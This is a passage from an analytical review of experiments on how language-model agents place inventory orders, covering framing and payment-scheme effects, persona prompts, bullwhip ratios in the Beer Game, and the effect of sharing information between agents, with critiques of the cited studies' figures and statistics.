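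The paper gives few numbers for this. Qwen-2.5-72B had an anchor factor of 0.70 under profit wording and 0.74 under cost wording. In the wodget task, that would make the order 3 units smaller under cost wording. GPT-4o had factors of 1 and 0.925, equivalent to about 150 and 156 units, but the paper doesn't specify which wording produced which factor. It discusses only one factor for each of the other three models.

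A reversal would also have required a large shift, since Qwen would have had to raise its order by more than 50 units to go from below the best quantity to above it. A shift of 15 units would be a framing effect too, but this experiment could easily have missed it. If a model's orders vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 30 units, the difference between two 20-round averages has a standard error of about 9 units, even if the rounds are independent.

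### Why one-off choices are different

All six conversational models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment were sensitive to gain and loss wording in single choices when the prompt contained only the choice. The AIM-Bench result is consistent with this, because the ordering task lacks most of the features that make those choices sensitive to wording.

One difference is that the 600-lives problem offers a sure option, saving 200 people, and the ordering task mostly does not. A buyer can guarantee a profit of zero by ordering nothing, but no order has a certain mismatch cost. A preference for certainty therefore has little scope to affect orders, particularly under cost wording.

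The options in the 600-lives problem are also equally good on average, so a small effect of wording can change which one is chosen. The same effect might change an order quantity by only a few units, and moving the order further from the best quantity costs money.

Prospect theory may not predict a reversal here. Under cost wording every outcome is a loss, so the theory predicts that buyers will seek risk, but the larger order is no longer clearly the riskier choice. With uniform demand up to 300, an order of 225 can lose at most 675 francs, from either 75 missed sales or 225 leftover units. The maximum loss is 1,350 francs for an order of 150 and 900 francs for an order of 300.

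In fact, 225 is at least as likely as any other order to keep the mismatch cost below any given amount. To keep it within 540 francs, for example, demand can be up to 60 units above the order or 180 below it. At 225 that whole range lies between 0 and 300, which gives an 80% chance of success. At 150, the bottom of the range falls below zero and the chance drops to 70%. A buyer who cares only about mismatch cost should therefore order 225, whatever their attitude to risk. Cost wording might bring a cautious buyer up to the best order, but it gives no reason to go past it. (This argument needs uniform demand and a buyer who judges every outcome against perfect foresight.)

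Unlike the 600-lives problem, the ordering task is repeated. After the first round, the prompt also contains past orders and results, so the wording of the goal may have less influence. A framing effect could be large in round 1 and gone by round 10, and a 20-round average might hide it. First-round orders alone would be a better comparison with the 600-lives problem, provided that each model played many separate games.

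The cost wording might also improve orders for a reason unrelated to risk, by making the arithmetic easier. If it states the costs of a missed sale and a leftover unit, the agent has the two numbers it needs to compute the critical ratio.

### Framing in human ordering experiments

Experiments with people fit the idea that repetition weakens the framing effect. In *The Use of Framing in Inventory Decisions*, Schultz, Robinson and colleagues (2018) tried to use framing to make people order more of a high-margin product. Across an exploratory experiment and five treatments, risk preferences reversed only when the researchers asked a single question rather than several. They concluded that nobody should rely on risk reversal without testing it first, and Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about models.

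*Exploring Framing Effects in Inventory Control Decisions* (2016) reports two experiments in which the way the problem was presented changed people's orders. Even where this effect faded, inventory levels and performance could suffer for longer because stock carried over. The newsvendor task can't show this because every round starts with no stock.

*The newsvendor problem*, a pair of experiments on prospect theory and feedback, found the opposite of pull-to-centre. People ordered more than the best quantity when leftovers cost less than missed sales, and less than the best quantity when missed sales cost less. The researchers attribute this to the relative size of the two costs, which they say puts buyers in a loss frame or a gain frame, whatever the wording. Many other experiments have found pull-to-centre, including the replication that Davis and Flicker describe, so this result probably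 depends on something particular to the experiments' design.

### When the payments are described differently

Another kind of rewording does change how both people and models place repeated orders. Chen, Kök and Tong (2013), in *The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions*, compared three ways of paying for the same stock. The table uses a price of $2 and a unit cost of $1, and its last column shows what happens when a shop orders 10 units and sells 7.

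| Who finances the order | At the time of ordering | After demand is known | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop | Pay $1 per unit ordered | Receive $2 per unit sold | −10 + 14 = $4 |
| The supplier | Nothing | Receive $1 per unit sold, pay $1 per leftover | 7 − 3 = $4 |
| The customer | Receive $1 per unit ordered | Refund $2 per leftover | 10 − 6 = $4 |

People ordered the most when the shop financed the order and the least when the customer did. With supplier financing, they came close to the best quantity. In the first study, an unsold unit and a missed sale cost the same, so the best order was the median demand and the pull to the centre couldn't distort the results. In the second study, all the money changed hands after demand was known, and the pattern remained, so the description of the financing was enough to produce it.

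Two familiar explanations do not fit these results. If people disliked losses in each stage of payment separately, they would order too little under all three schemes. If they discounted later payments, they would order the least when the shop paid up front. Chen, Kök and Tong propose instead that people give too little weight to payments made at the time of ordering, much as a prepaid holiday can feel free by the time it starts. If those payments count for only a fraction β of their value, the buyer acts as if the critical ratio were (p − βc)/p under shop financing, which is too high, and β(p − c)/p under customer financing, which is too low.

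Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with language models, using their dice task, where average demand and the best order are both 10.5. They compared shop and customer financing, with 25 simulated participants per scheme and 25 rounds each. Seven of the 11 models ordered significantly more under shop financing, as people do. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini, the two smaller LLaMA models and the smallest Qwen. Their appendix gives averages for five models.

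| Model | Shop finances | Customer finances | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 11.45 | 9.87 | 1.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.78 | 10.25 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.97 | 7.49 | 2.48 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.98 | 9.06 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-70B | 9.95 | 9.50 | 0.45 |

(The LLaMA-70B figures match a run in which the prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning first. Without that request, it ordered 9.20 and 7.93.)

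This is the best evidence that wording can affect a model's orders even after many rounds of feedback. Qwen-72B is a useful comparison because Zhao and colleagues also tested it. Its orders shifted by 0.92 units, about 0.3 standard deviations of demand, which would be roughly 27 units in the wodget task. Changing the wording from profit to cost moved its orders by the equivalent of 3 units.

Models might show this effect without discounting past payments. Under shop financing, a missed sale costs $1, because the shop loses $2 of revenue but saves the $1 it would have paid for the unit. A model that left out the saving would put the cost of a missed sale at $2 and order 12. Under customer financing, a leftover also costs $1, because the shop refunds $2 but has already received $1. A model that counted only the refund would order 9. Both errors would shift orders in the observed direction,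 and Qwen-72B's average order under customer financing was almost exactly 9. Its order under shop financing was far from 12, though, so these errors can't fully explain the effect.

The payment scheme may also help explain why GPT-4 places high orders for both products. The wodget prompt describes costs and revenue in the same way as shop financing. Under that scheme, GPT-4 ordered 0.95 units above the best quantity in the dice task, or about 28 units when rescaled to the spread of wodget demand. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the midpoint of its two wodget orders was 29 units above average demand. The close match may be coincidence, and the payment scheme doesn't explain why GPT-4 barely responded to the unit cost. An easy test would be to rewrite the wodget prompt with supplier financing, which should lower GPT-4's orders for both products if the scheme is responsible.

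### Telling an agent to be cautious

Some researchers have changed models' orders much more directly, by telling the models what attitude to take. When a model follows an instruction to be cautious, this shows only that it follows instructions, though such experiments are sometimes read as evidence about risk preferences.

Feng and colleagues told risk-averse agents to under-order and risk-seeking ones to over-order, and both groups did.

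*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk aversion" in the opposite sense. Its agents, which seem to run on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played the Beer Game for 24 periods, with one agent at each of four stages. Risk-averse agents were told to avoid running out above all else, hold more inventory and place larger orders earlier, while risk-seeking agents were told to keep inventory low. In a sample round, the risk-averse retailer ordered 12 units to maintain its "safety buffer", although customer demand never exceeded 8.

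So a "risk-averse" agent stocked less in the newsvendor task and more in the Beer Game. Both policies can make sense, since unsold stock is the main danger in the newsvendor task and a backlog costs twice as much as spare stock in this Beer Game. But each prompt already specified the cautious policy and instructed the model to follow it.

*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, a 2025 conference paper, compared four versions of an inventory agent: default, risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking. The risk-averse agents tended to maximise inventory, while the other three didn't differ significantly in their focus on profit. This suggests that the labels didn't set a general attitude to risk, which should also have made the risk-seeking agents differ from the neutral ones.

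It is better to measure a persona's effect before relying on it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight persona texts with 50 agents each in a foraging game with a predator, and estimated each agent's attitude to risk from its choices. On a scale where 1 means caring only about the average result, the text chosen for the risk-averse persona scored 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.41). The paper also warns that naming a trait directly, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", ties the agent's behaviour to the label.

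The same method could work for stock orders, with a persona text that mentions neither inventory nor order size. An agent that has really adopted a cautious attitude should order less when the main risk is unsold stock and more when the main risk is running out, without being told which risk is greater.

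## How order swings grow along a supply chain

In the Beer Game, unlike in the newsvendor task, stock and unfilled orders carry over from week to week, goods take weeks to arrive, and each player's orders become the next player's demand. One bad order can therefore disturb the whole chain for a long time.

### The rules of the Beer Game

The game grew out of Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics in the late 1950s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews its own. Every stage goes through the same steps each week:

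1. Goods that the supplier sent earlier arrive.
2. An order comes in from the stage below, or from customers in the retailer's case.
3. The stage ships what it can. Anything it can't ship becomes a backlog, which it must fill later.
4. It pays 0.5 for each unit left in stock and 1 for each unit of backlog.
5. It decides how much to order.

In a common version of the game, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the goods take another two to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The wholesaler sees the retailer's orders, which reflect both real demand and the retailer's attempts to rebuild its stock.

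### Ordering the same goods again

Suppose the wholesaler normally gets an order for 4 units a week and keeps 12 in stock. Its own orders take four weeks to arrive, so 16 units are always on their way. In week 1 the retailer orders 8 units, then goes back to 4. The wholesaler's stock drops to 8, so it needs to order 4 extra units just once.

A wholesaler who counts the goods on their way orders 8 units in week 1 and 4 in every later week. Stock stays at 8 until the extra units arrive in week 5. Another wholesaler counts only the goods on the shelves, and each week orders 4 units plus however many the shelves are short of 12. The shelves still hold 8 units in weeks 2, 3 and 4, so this wholesaler orders the missing 4 again in each of those weeks.

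| Week | Retailer's order | Order, counting goods on their way | Order, forgetting them | Stock, forgetting them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 each week | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 each week | 16, 20, 24 |
| 9 to 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 each week | 24, 20, 16 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 13 to 15 | 4 | 4 | 8, 12, 16 | 8, 4, 0 |

The forgetful wholesaler orders 16 extra units to replace 4, then nothing for six weeks, and then even more than the first time. The distributor receives orders ranging from 0 to 16 units, although the retailer changed its order only once.

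### The bullwhip ratio

The bullwhip ratio is the standard deviation of the orders a stage places divided by the standard deviation of the demand it receives. Over the 15 weeks in the table, it is about 5 for the forgetful wholesaler and exactly 1 for the other. Some studies measure every stage against customer demand instead. Many compare variances, which are squared standard deviations, so a variance ratio of 4 is a bullwhip ratio of 2.

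A steady restocking rule gives a ratio of 1 when demand is stable and its distribution is known. The rule sets a fixed target for stock on hand, minus backlog, plus goods on order, and tops up to that target every week. Since the last order, this total has fallen by exactly the latest demand, so the new order equals the latest demand and varies just as much. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated such a rule in a four-stage chain and got ratios of about 1.03 to 1.09. (This isn't demand chasing, because the order only replaces what the stage has just sold.)

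The ratio can be above 1 even when nobody has made a mistake. In the classic game, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. If the wholesaler in the example knew that such a rise was permanent, it should order 24 units that week: 8 to replace what it had just sold and 16 to bring the four weeks of deliveries up to the new rate.

Forecasting also amplifies demand. If the target moves with a forecast, each order equals the latest demand plus the change in the target. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, work out the effect for a simplified chain. The forecast moves a fraction λ of the way toward each new demand figure, and the target is θ weeks of forecast demand. Each stage then multiplies the variance of orders by at least

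1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

With λ = 0.2 and θ = 5, the variance of orders grows by a factor of about 4.1 at every stage, so the standard deviation roughly doubles. This amplification is an error only if the buyer already knows that demand is stable. In 1997 Hau Lee and colleagues listed four ordinary causes of the bullwhip effect, which were forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing by suppliers and changing prices.

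### What people do

People amplify swings in demand even without those four causes. John Sterman's 1989 experiment traced the swings largely to players who did not fully count what they had already ordered. On average, his players closed about 26% of a gap in their stock each week, and a unit on order reduced their next order only 34% as much as a unit on the shelf. Joo and colleagues ran an ordering rule with these averages in their own chain. The ratio of order swings to swings in customer demand rose from 0.9 at the retailer to 1.9 at the factory, and the rule cost more than twice as much as steady restocking.

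In a 2006 experiment, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed the four ordinary causes of the bullwhip effect. Prices stayed constant, nobody had to order in batches, suppliers did not ration, and every player knew that customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. The effect remained, and Croson and Donohue also attributed part of it to players neglecting goods they had ordered but not yet received.

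In a 2023 replication of the game, the median variance of orders without information sharing was 20 in Dallas and 31 in Madison, compared with 6.7 for customer demand, according to figures in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The standard deviation of orders was therefore about 1.7 times that of demand in Dallas and 2.2 times in Madison. The mean variances were much higher, at 8,434 in Dallas and 1,148 in Madison, because a few people placed enormous orders.

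### How much models amplify demand

All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested showed a bullwhip effect when each agent saw only its own stage. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite was the only model that showed no anchoring in their newsvendor task, yet it had the highest bullwhip ratios, 19.22 and 28.61, compared with 13.78 and 23.07 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Its skill at placing a single order apparently didn't help it handle delays and leftover stock.

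Their discussion doesn't explain how the two figures in each pair differ. The formula compares neighbouring stages, so the figures could describe two successive links in the chain. But ratios for successive links multiply, so Gemini's orders at the upper stage would have varied about 550 times as much as demand at the bottom. Gemini's chain cost only about 30 per period on average, which is hard to reconcile with swings that large unless unit costs were tiny. The figures might instead measure two stages against the same demand, or come from two versions of the game.

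Zhao and colleagues attribute the order swings to overestimated demand. Their cost table makes this doubtful, because average stock in the Beer Game ranged from zero to about half of one period's demand. Agents that consistently overestimated demand should have had more stock left over.

Newer models have given very different results in similar games. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small reasoning models in a four-company chain adapted from a classroom game. Each game lasted 12 periods, and a company that ran out of stock lost the sale. The agents could post public messages and often shared their stock and forecasts. The table gives approximate ratios of order swings to swings in customer demand in games without a disruption, converted from variances.

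| Buyer | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes on each order unchanged | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Restocking rule with a forecast | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

All three models amplified swings in demand, but the restocking rule did too, because its target followed a forecast. GLM's order swings were close to the rule's or smaller, except at the supplier. Luna's were already large at the retailer and hardly grew further up the chain.

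Amar attributes much of the amplification to batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, and one typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Real firms batch orders to save on a fixed cost for each delivery, but this game had no such cost. (The program also recorded failed model calls as orders of zero, although only seven of DeepSeek's 288 calls and one of Luna's failed in these runs.)

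By contrast, the four models that Joo and colleagues tested had average ratios below 1 at every stage in normal conditions. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all run with low reasoning effort. Each agent's prompt included the demand distribution, its goods on order and its full record, along with the goal of minimising the chain's total cost. Amar's agents received six periods of history, and only the retailer received a demand forecast. Either the models or the prompts could explain the difference.

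An agent can have a low ratio because it orders very smoothly and still keep far too much stock. The chains run by Terra, Sol, Opus and Sonnet cost 4%, 16%, 44% and 77% more than steady restocking, and the two Claude chains cost more mainly because they held more stock.

### Costs compared with student teams

Long and colleagues compared models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the Beer Game in teams. The models ran all four stages with no shared information and no limits on their orders. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The table gives the cost of a 20-week game for the other models, averaged over repeated runs. The students' median comes from the individual team results.

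| Buyer | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Qwen-3 4B or Qwen2.5 3B | 728 |

Long and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 mini cut costs by a third compared with people. But that comparison uses the mean of 11 teams, four of which spent between 4,700 and 8,800. Compared with the median team, GPT-5 mini cost 23% more and Llama 4 Maverick 20% more. Five teams spent less than 1,100, and the best spent 695, slightly less than Qwen's average. The mean is still the right figure for a company that would have to pay for the disasters, but 11 teams are too few to measure it well. (Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920.)

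Which model ranked first is unclear, because the text names Qwen-3 4B but the cost table lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older conversational model. The discrepancy matters because Long and colleagues attribute the improvement over older models to reasoning. They also count Llama 4 Maverick as a reasoning model, although it answers directly. The clearest evidence for their explanation is the 70% fall in cost from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, but those two models differ in more than reasoning. The identical figures for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini may be a copying error.

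### Different results from identical games

Costs varied widely between runs of the same model. Long and colleagues played a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the prompt and customer demand the same. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average, and reached 8,644 in its worst run. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 4,026, with a standard deviation of 52% and a worst run of 8,912. Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585, with a standard deviation of 26% and a worst run of 2,847.

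They then measured how much each stage's order in a given week varied across the 30 runs. They call it agent bullwhip when this variation grows from one stage to the next, or from one week to the next at the same stage. Qwen-3 4B showed both. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely. The ordinary bullwhip ratio can't detect differences between runs because it measures how much orders vary within one game.

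The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. Changing demand can't explain that result, so the differences must have started with the model's own randomness.

Small differences can grow quickly in the simplified chain from the forecasting example, even if each stage's target varies randomly with a standard deviation of only 1 unit. A stage that orders one unit too many this week will order one too few next week to get back to its target. The supplier revises its forecast after each change and passes on a larger swing. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 5, this randomness alone gives orders a standard deviation of about 1.4 units at the retailer and at least 13.5 at the factory. These numbers are only a rough guide because the calculation allows orders to fall below zero, which can't happen in practice.

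Long and colleagues also asked the model for 10 or 100 answers each week and used the most common one, but large differences between runs remained. Their calculation suggests that this is because voting leaves a little randomness, which the chain amplifies. They instead take the differences as evidence that the model has a poor ordering policy and that more samples just repeat the same flawed reasoning. A poor policy would explain bad orders but not the differences between runs, because a model that followed it consistently would place the same orders in every run.

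Amar found similar instability in GPT-6 Luna. In games with a fire at the supplier's plant, Amar ran Luna twice on the same demand, with no failed calls in either run. In one pair of runs, the supplier's ratio rose from about 2.8 to 11.6, and in another it fell from 9.7 to 5.3. A ranking of models based on a few games each could easily reverse if someone ran the games again.

### Whether models forget goods on order

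Jiang and colleagues tested for this in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, using Croson and Donohue's version of the game. They fitted a regression that estimates how much an agent's order falls for each extra unit in stock and for each extra unit on order. The two effects should be equal. In every condition, goods on order reduced the next order by less than goods in stock did. A simple rule that tracked recent demand showed no such difference. The paper reports the statistical significance of the difference but not its size, so it doesn't establish whether the models underweighted goods on order more than people do.

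An agent also needs a record of the orders it has placed but not yet received. The retailer prompt in Long and colleagues' paper includes the last order and the last delivery, with an optional field for goods in transit. If that field was empty, the agent could not have counted several weeks of outstanding orders, however well it reasoned.

Joo and colleagues stated the number of goods on order in every prompt and reported how much weight each model gave them. Terra gave a unit on order 69% to 90% of the weight of a unit in stock, depending on the stage of the supply chain. Opus gave it 52% to 84% and Sol 47% to 80%, so all three did better than Sterman's players, who gave it 34%. Sonnet did worse than the players, giving it 27% as the importer, which replaces the distributor in this chain, and 13% as the wholesaler. As the retailer and the factory, Sonnet ordered slightly more when more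 goods were already on their way.

Sonnet should therefore have produced the largest swings, yet its ratios were below 1 in normal conditions, probably because it closed only 6% to 8% of a gap in its stock each day. The forgetful wholesaler in the example closed the whole gap every week. At Sonnet's pace, the wholesaler would have ordered about 0.3 extra units a week for a shortage of 4 units, and repeating that for four weeks would have done little harm.

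The neglect raised costs when Joo and colleagues added warnings that a typhoon might close the importer's port for three days. While the port was closed, the Sonnet importer ordered about 2 extra units a day, although none could arrive until it reopened. The Opus and Sol importers ordered less. The warnings raised the Sonnet chain's average cost by 169, compared with 17 to 62 for the other three chains. With only four models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

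### Chains that mix stronger and weaker models

A company could replace its ordering agent with a better one while its suppliers and customers keep their old ones. Jiang and colleagues simulated this with two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran each arrangement 32 times, with 20 periods per run. The results below are for supply chains in which all four agents used the same model and shared no information.

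| Model at all four stages | Median ratio to customer demand | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 751 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 487 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 642 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 567 |

The weaker models' ratios were close to those of the people in Dallas (1.8) and Madison (2.2), and the stronger models' ratios were lower. Jiang and colleagues then put one stronger agent into a chain of weaker ones. The stronger agent helped moderately as the retailer. As the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, it reduced its own cost but raised the total cost above that of a chain with only weaker agents.

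They explain this by short-sightedness and self-interest. The self-interest explanation needs qualifying, because the game scored each agent on its own cost and the prompt told it to decide "solely based on your own current state". An agent that saved money for its own stage was doing what the prompt asked. It could do so by holding less stock, which leaves the next stage waiting for goods and paying for a backlog. A stronger agent is better placed at the retailer, which sees real customer demand. If the retailer orders more steadily, every stage above it receives a clearer signal.

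Jiang and colleagues graph the increase in total cost but don't test whether it exceeds the variation between runs, which can be large in this game. The pattern disappeared when the agents could see one another's stock and backlogs.

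## What sharing information between agents changes

In most of the Beer Game experiments, each agent saw only its own stage of the supply chain. With information sharing, it can also see other agents' stock, orders or demand. Sharing is meant to make orders swing less and lower the whole chain's costs, but orders can become steadier without costs falling.

### What shared data could correct

Sharing customer demand helps stages that would otherwise have to forecast from distorted orders. In the simplified chain from the forecasting example, every stage at least quadruples the variance of orders, so after four stages the standard deviation is about 17 times that of customer demand. If all four stages forecast from customer demand instead, and orders reach each supplier at once, every stage adds the same change of target to the order it passes on. Replacing θ with 4θ in the formula for one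 stage then gives a standard deviation for the factory's orders of only about 5 times that of demand. If everyone already knows the demand distribution, nobody needs to update a forecast, and this benefit disappears.

Partners' stock levels help a supplier interpret an order. The forgetful wholesaler ordered 8 units a week for four weeks because it was 4 units short and kept reordering them. A distributor that saw only those orders might conclude that demand had doubled. If it also saw that the wholesaler was just 4 units below its usual stock, it could infer that the large orders would soon stop. Similarly, a buyer that can see its supplier has run out knows why a delivery is late and has less reason to order the goods again.

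Data on goods in transit can fill a gap in an agent's records, but it can't correct a tendency to give those goods too little weight. A summary from a central coordinator does more, because the coordinator can do some of the analysis for the agent.

Sharing information probably won't correct a single agent's pull toward average demand when the agent already knows the distribution. In the wodget task, the best order depends only on the price, the unit cost and the demand distribution. GPT-4 had all three in its prompt and still ordered about 180 units of both products. Knowing another agent's stock or sales would not help it find the right order, and other GPT-4 agents' orders would mostly be similar to its own. Data from other shops would help a seller who had to estimate the distribution, but the seller would still have to turn that estimate into an order, which is the step GPT-4 got wrong.

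### Sharing stock levels among people

The human baseline comes from *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2003), a draft of their 2006 paper. They had 88 business students at the University of Minnesota play a 48-week Beer Game in teams of four. All players knew the distribution of customer demand, and every team faced the same demand. Players in eleven teams saw only their own stage, while players in the other eleven also saw a bar chart, updated weekly, of the stock or backlog at all four stages.

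| Stage | Variance of orders, own stage only | Variance of orders, stock shared | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Sharing reduced the swings, mostly at the two upper stages, but did not eliminate them. Variance still rose from one stage to the next in 69% of cases, compared with 82% without sharing. The evidence for the overall reduction is weaker than it looks. Croson and Donohue call their test two-tailed, but their p-value of 0.028 is one-tailed, and the two-tailed value would be about 0.055. The test also treats the 44 players in each condition as independent, although players on the same team affected one another's orders.

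Players still neglected goods on order when they had the chart. A unit on order reduced their next order only 15% as much as a unit in stock, compared with 12% without sharing, and 42 of the 44 players with the chart gave goods on order less weight than stock. Croson and Donohue therefore suggest that the improvement came from upstream players using the chart to anticipate orders from downstream. They speculate that the manufacturer's view of the retailer's stock matters most, but every player with the chart saw all of it, so the experiment can't show which part helped.

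In the 2023 replication, sharing information lowered the median variance of orders from 31 to 20 in Madison (p = 0.048) and from 20 to 18 in Dallas (p = 0.22), according to figures in the paper by Jiang and colleagues.

### The same experiment with models

Language models have not reliably reproduced this result. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with their 11 conversational models, using 11 teams per condition and 48 weeks. Their agents saw more than the students had, because the shared figure for each stage included goods on order as well as stock. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed a significant overall reduction in variance at the 1% level. (The appendix also gives a significant reduction for LLaMA-70B, but the results for its individual stages contradict this.)

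Sharing information seems to have increased variance more often than it reduced it, although Zhang and colleagues describe the other models as failing to use the shared information. Across 11 models and four stages, variance fell significantly in 9 of the 44 cases and rose about as clearly in 16. For LLaMA-8B and Qwen-7B, it rose at all four stages. The tests are one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 means that variance was higher with sharing.

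GPT-4 showed the reverse of the human pattern. When information was shared, its retailer and wholesaler ordered more steadily, but its distributor and factory had large spikes in order variance. An earlier GPT-4 replication by Samuel Kirshner also found no significant overall reduction in variance.

Jiang and colleagues got a much better result with the four models they also tested without sharing. In the sharing condition, every agent saw the stock and backlog at all four stages. The table shows the results for chains with the same model at every stage.

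| Model | Median variance, no sharing | Median variance, sharing | Total cost, no sharing | Total cost, sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 567 | 412 |

Variance fell significantly for all four models, and costs fell by 9% to 27%. GPT-5 had the largest saving, although its median variance fell only slightly. Its mean variance fell from 31 to 14, so sharing seems to have helped mainly by preventing a few very erratic sequences of orders.

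The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their data. Agents without shared information were told to consider only their own state, while agents with it were told to make "globally optimal decisions". An agent that had been saving money at its neighbours' expense might stop simply because it was told to consider the whole chain. The change in instructions could also explain why a stronger agent placed in a chain of weaker ones no longer raised the total cost. A third condition, with the instruction about global decisions but no shared data, would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of sharing data.

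This matters because Zhang and colleagues got a different result. DeepSeek-V3 was in both studies, but in theirs it improved only at the retailer. Their agents had the goal of minimising the team's cost whether or not they shared information, so the goal did not change when the data did. The studies also differed in length and in what agents saw, so the instruction may not fully explain the different results.

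Jiang and colleagues found that agents, like people, neglected goods on order whether or not they shared information, so the steadier orders did not come from removing this bias.

### Sharing with only one partner

Companies rarely want to show their stock levels to an entire supply chain, so *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing between just two neighbours: the retailer and wholesaler, the wholesaler and distributor, or the distributor and manufacturer. It compared these arrangements with full sharing and no sharing, using DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B.

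They report that every form of sharing significantly reduced the variance of orders and that sharing within one pair worked about as well as full sharing. Zhang and colleagues used the same Qwen and Llama models but found that variance tended to rise. Because the models were the same, the design of the game or the prompt must account for most of the difference.

The second result would be useful to companies, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper tests models against one another but reports no variances or costs for the separate sharing conditions, so one condition could be much better than another even if both beat no sharing. The experiment also does not test Croson and Donohue's idea about the manufacturer and the retailer's stock, because the pairs were always neighbours.

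In another experiment, the team started with a chain of Llama agents and substituted stronger models for the two that shared information. The variance of orders in these mixed chains was close to that in a chain of four Qwen agents. According to an earlier version of the paper, the benefit of including a stronger model has an upper limit. If the result holds for costs too, a company could get much of the benefit of a better model by upgrading only the two agents that share information.

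### When steadier orders are not better orders

Sharing had its largest effects in AIM-Bench, where Zhao and colleagues let each agent also see information about its partners. Qwen-2.5-72B's two bullwhip ratios fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73, but the swings remained large.

GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to 0, but Zhao and colleagues rightly do not count this as a success. They attribute the drop to the agents copying their partners' actions, which kept them from trying other strategies.

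A ratio near 0 means that a stage's orders hardly change when demand does. Suppose customers buy 0 to 8 units a week and a stage always orders 4. It orders the right amount on average, but it never makes up for unusually high or low demand, so the differences accumulate. After 20 weeks, its stock will typically be about 11 or 12 units above or below where it started. If it always orders 3, the expected shortage grows by one unit every week. A stage that never orders anything also has a ratio of 0.

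Copying alone also doesn't bring the ratio near 0. If a wholesaler copied each of the retailer's orders, its orders would vary exactly as much as the retailer's, and the ratio would be 1. For the ratio to be near 0, the agents would have to settle on roughly the same fixed number, perhaps because each saw the others ordering it. That seems plausible when several copies of one model are given the same figures, but confirming it would require the sequences of orders.

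Costs and stockouts should show whether GPT-4o's steady orders were any good, but two of the Beer Game columns in the published table are probably swapped. The stockout rate is the share of periods in which a stage runs out of stock, so it can't be above 1, yet its column contains values from 1.59 to 2.91. The neighbouring column, for average stock relative to demand, runs from 0 to 0.52, which would fit a stockout rate.

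With the columns swapped, GPT-4o never ran out of stock and held 2.9 periods' worth of demand, the most of the five models. Its average cost of 15.1 per period was the second lowest, after DeepSeek-V3's 14.7. This would fit a chain that orders steadily and has plenty of stock. But the table doesn't indicate whether the agents were sharing information, so it can't show whether sharing lowered costs in GPT-4o's chain or Qwen's.

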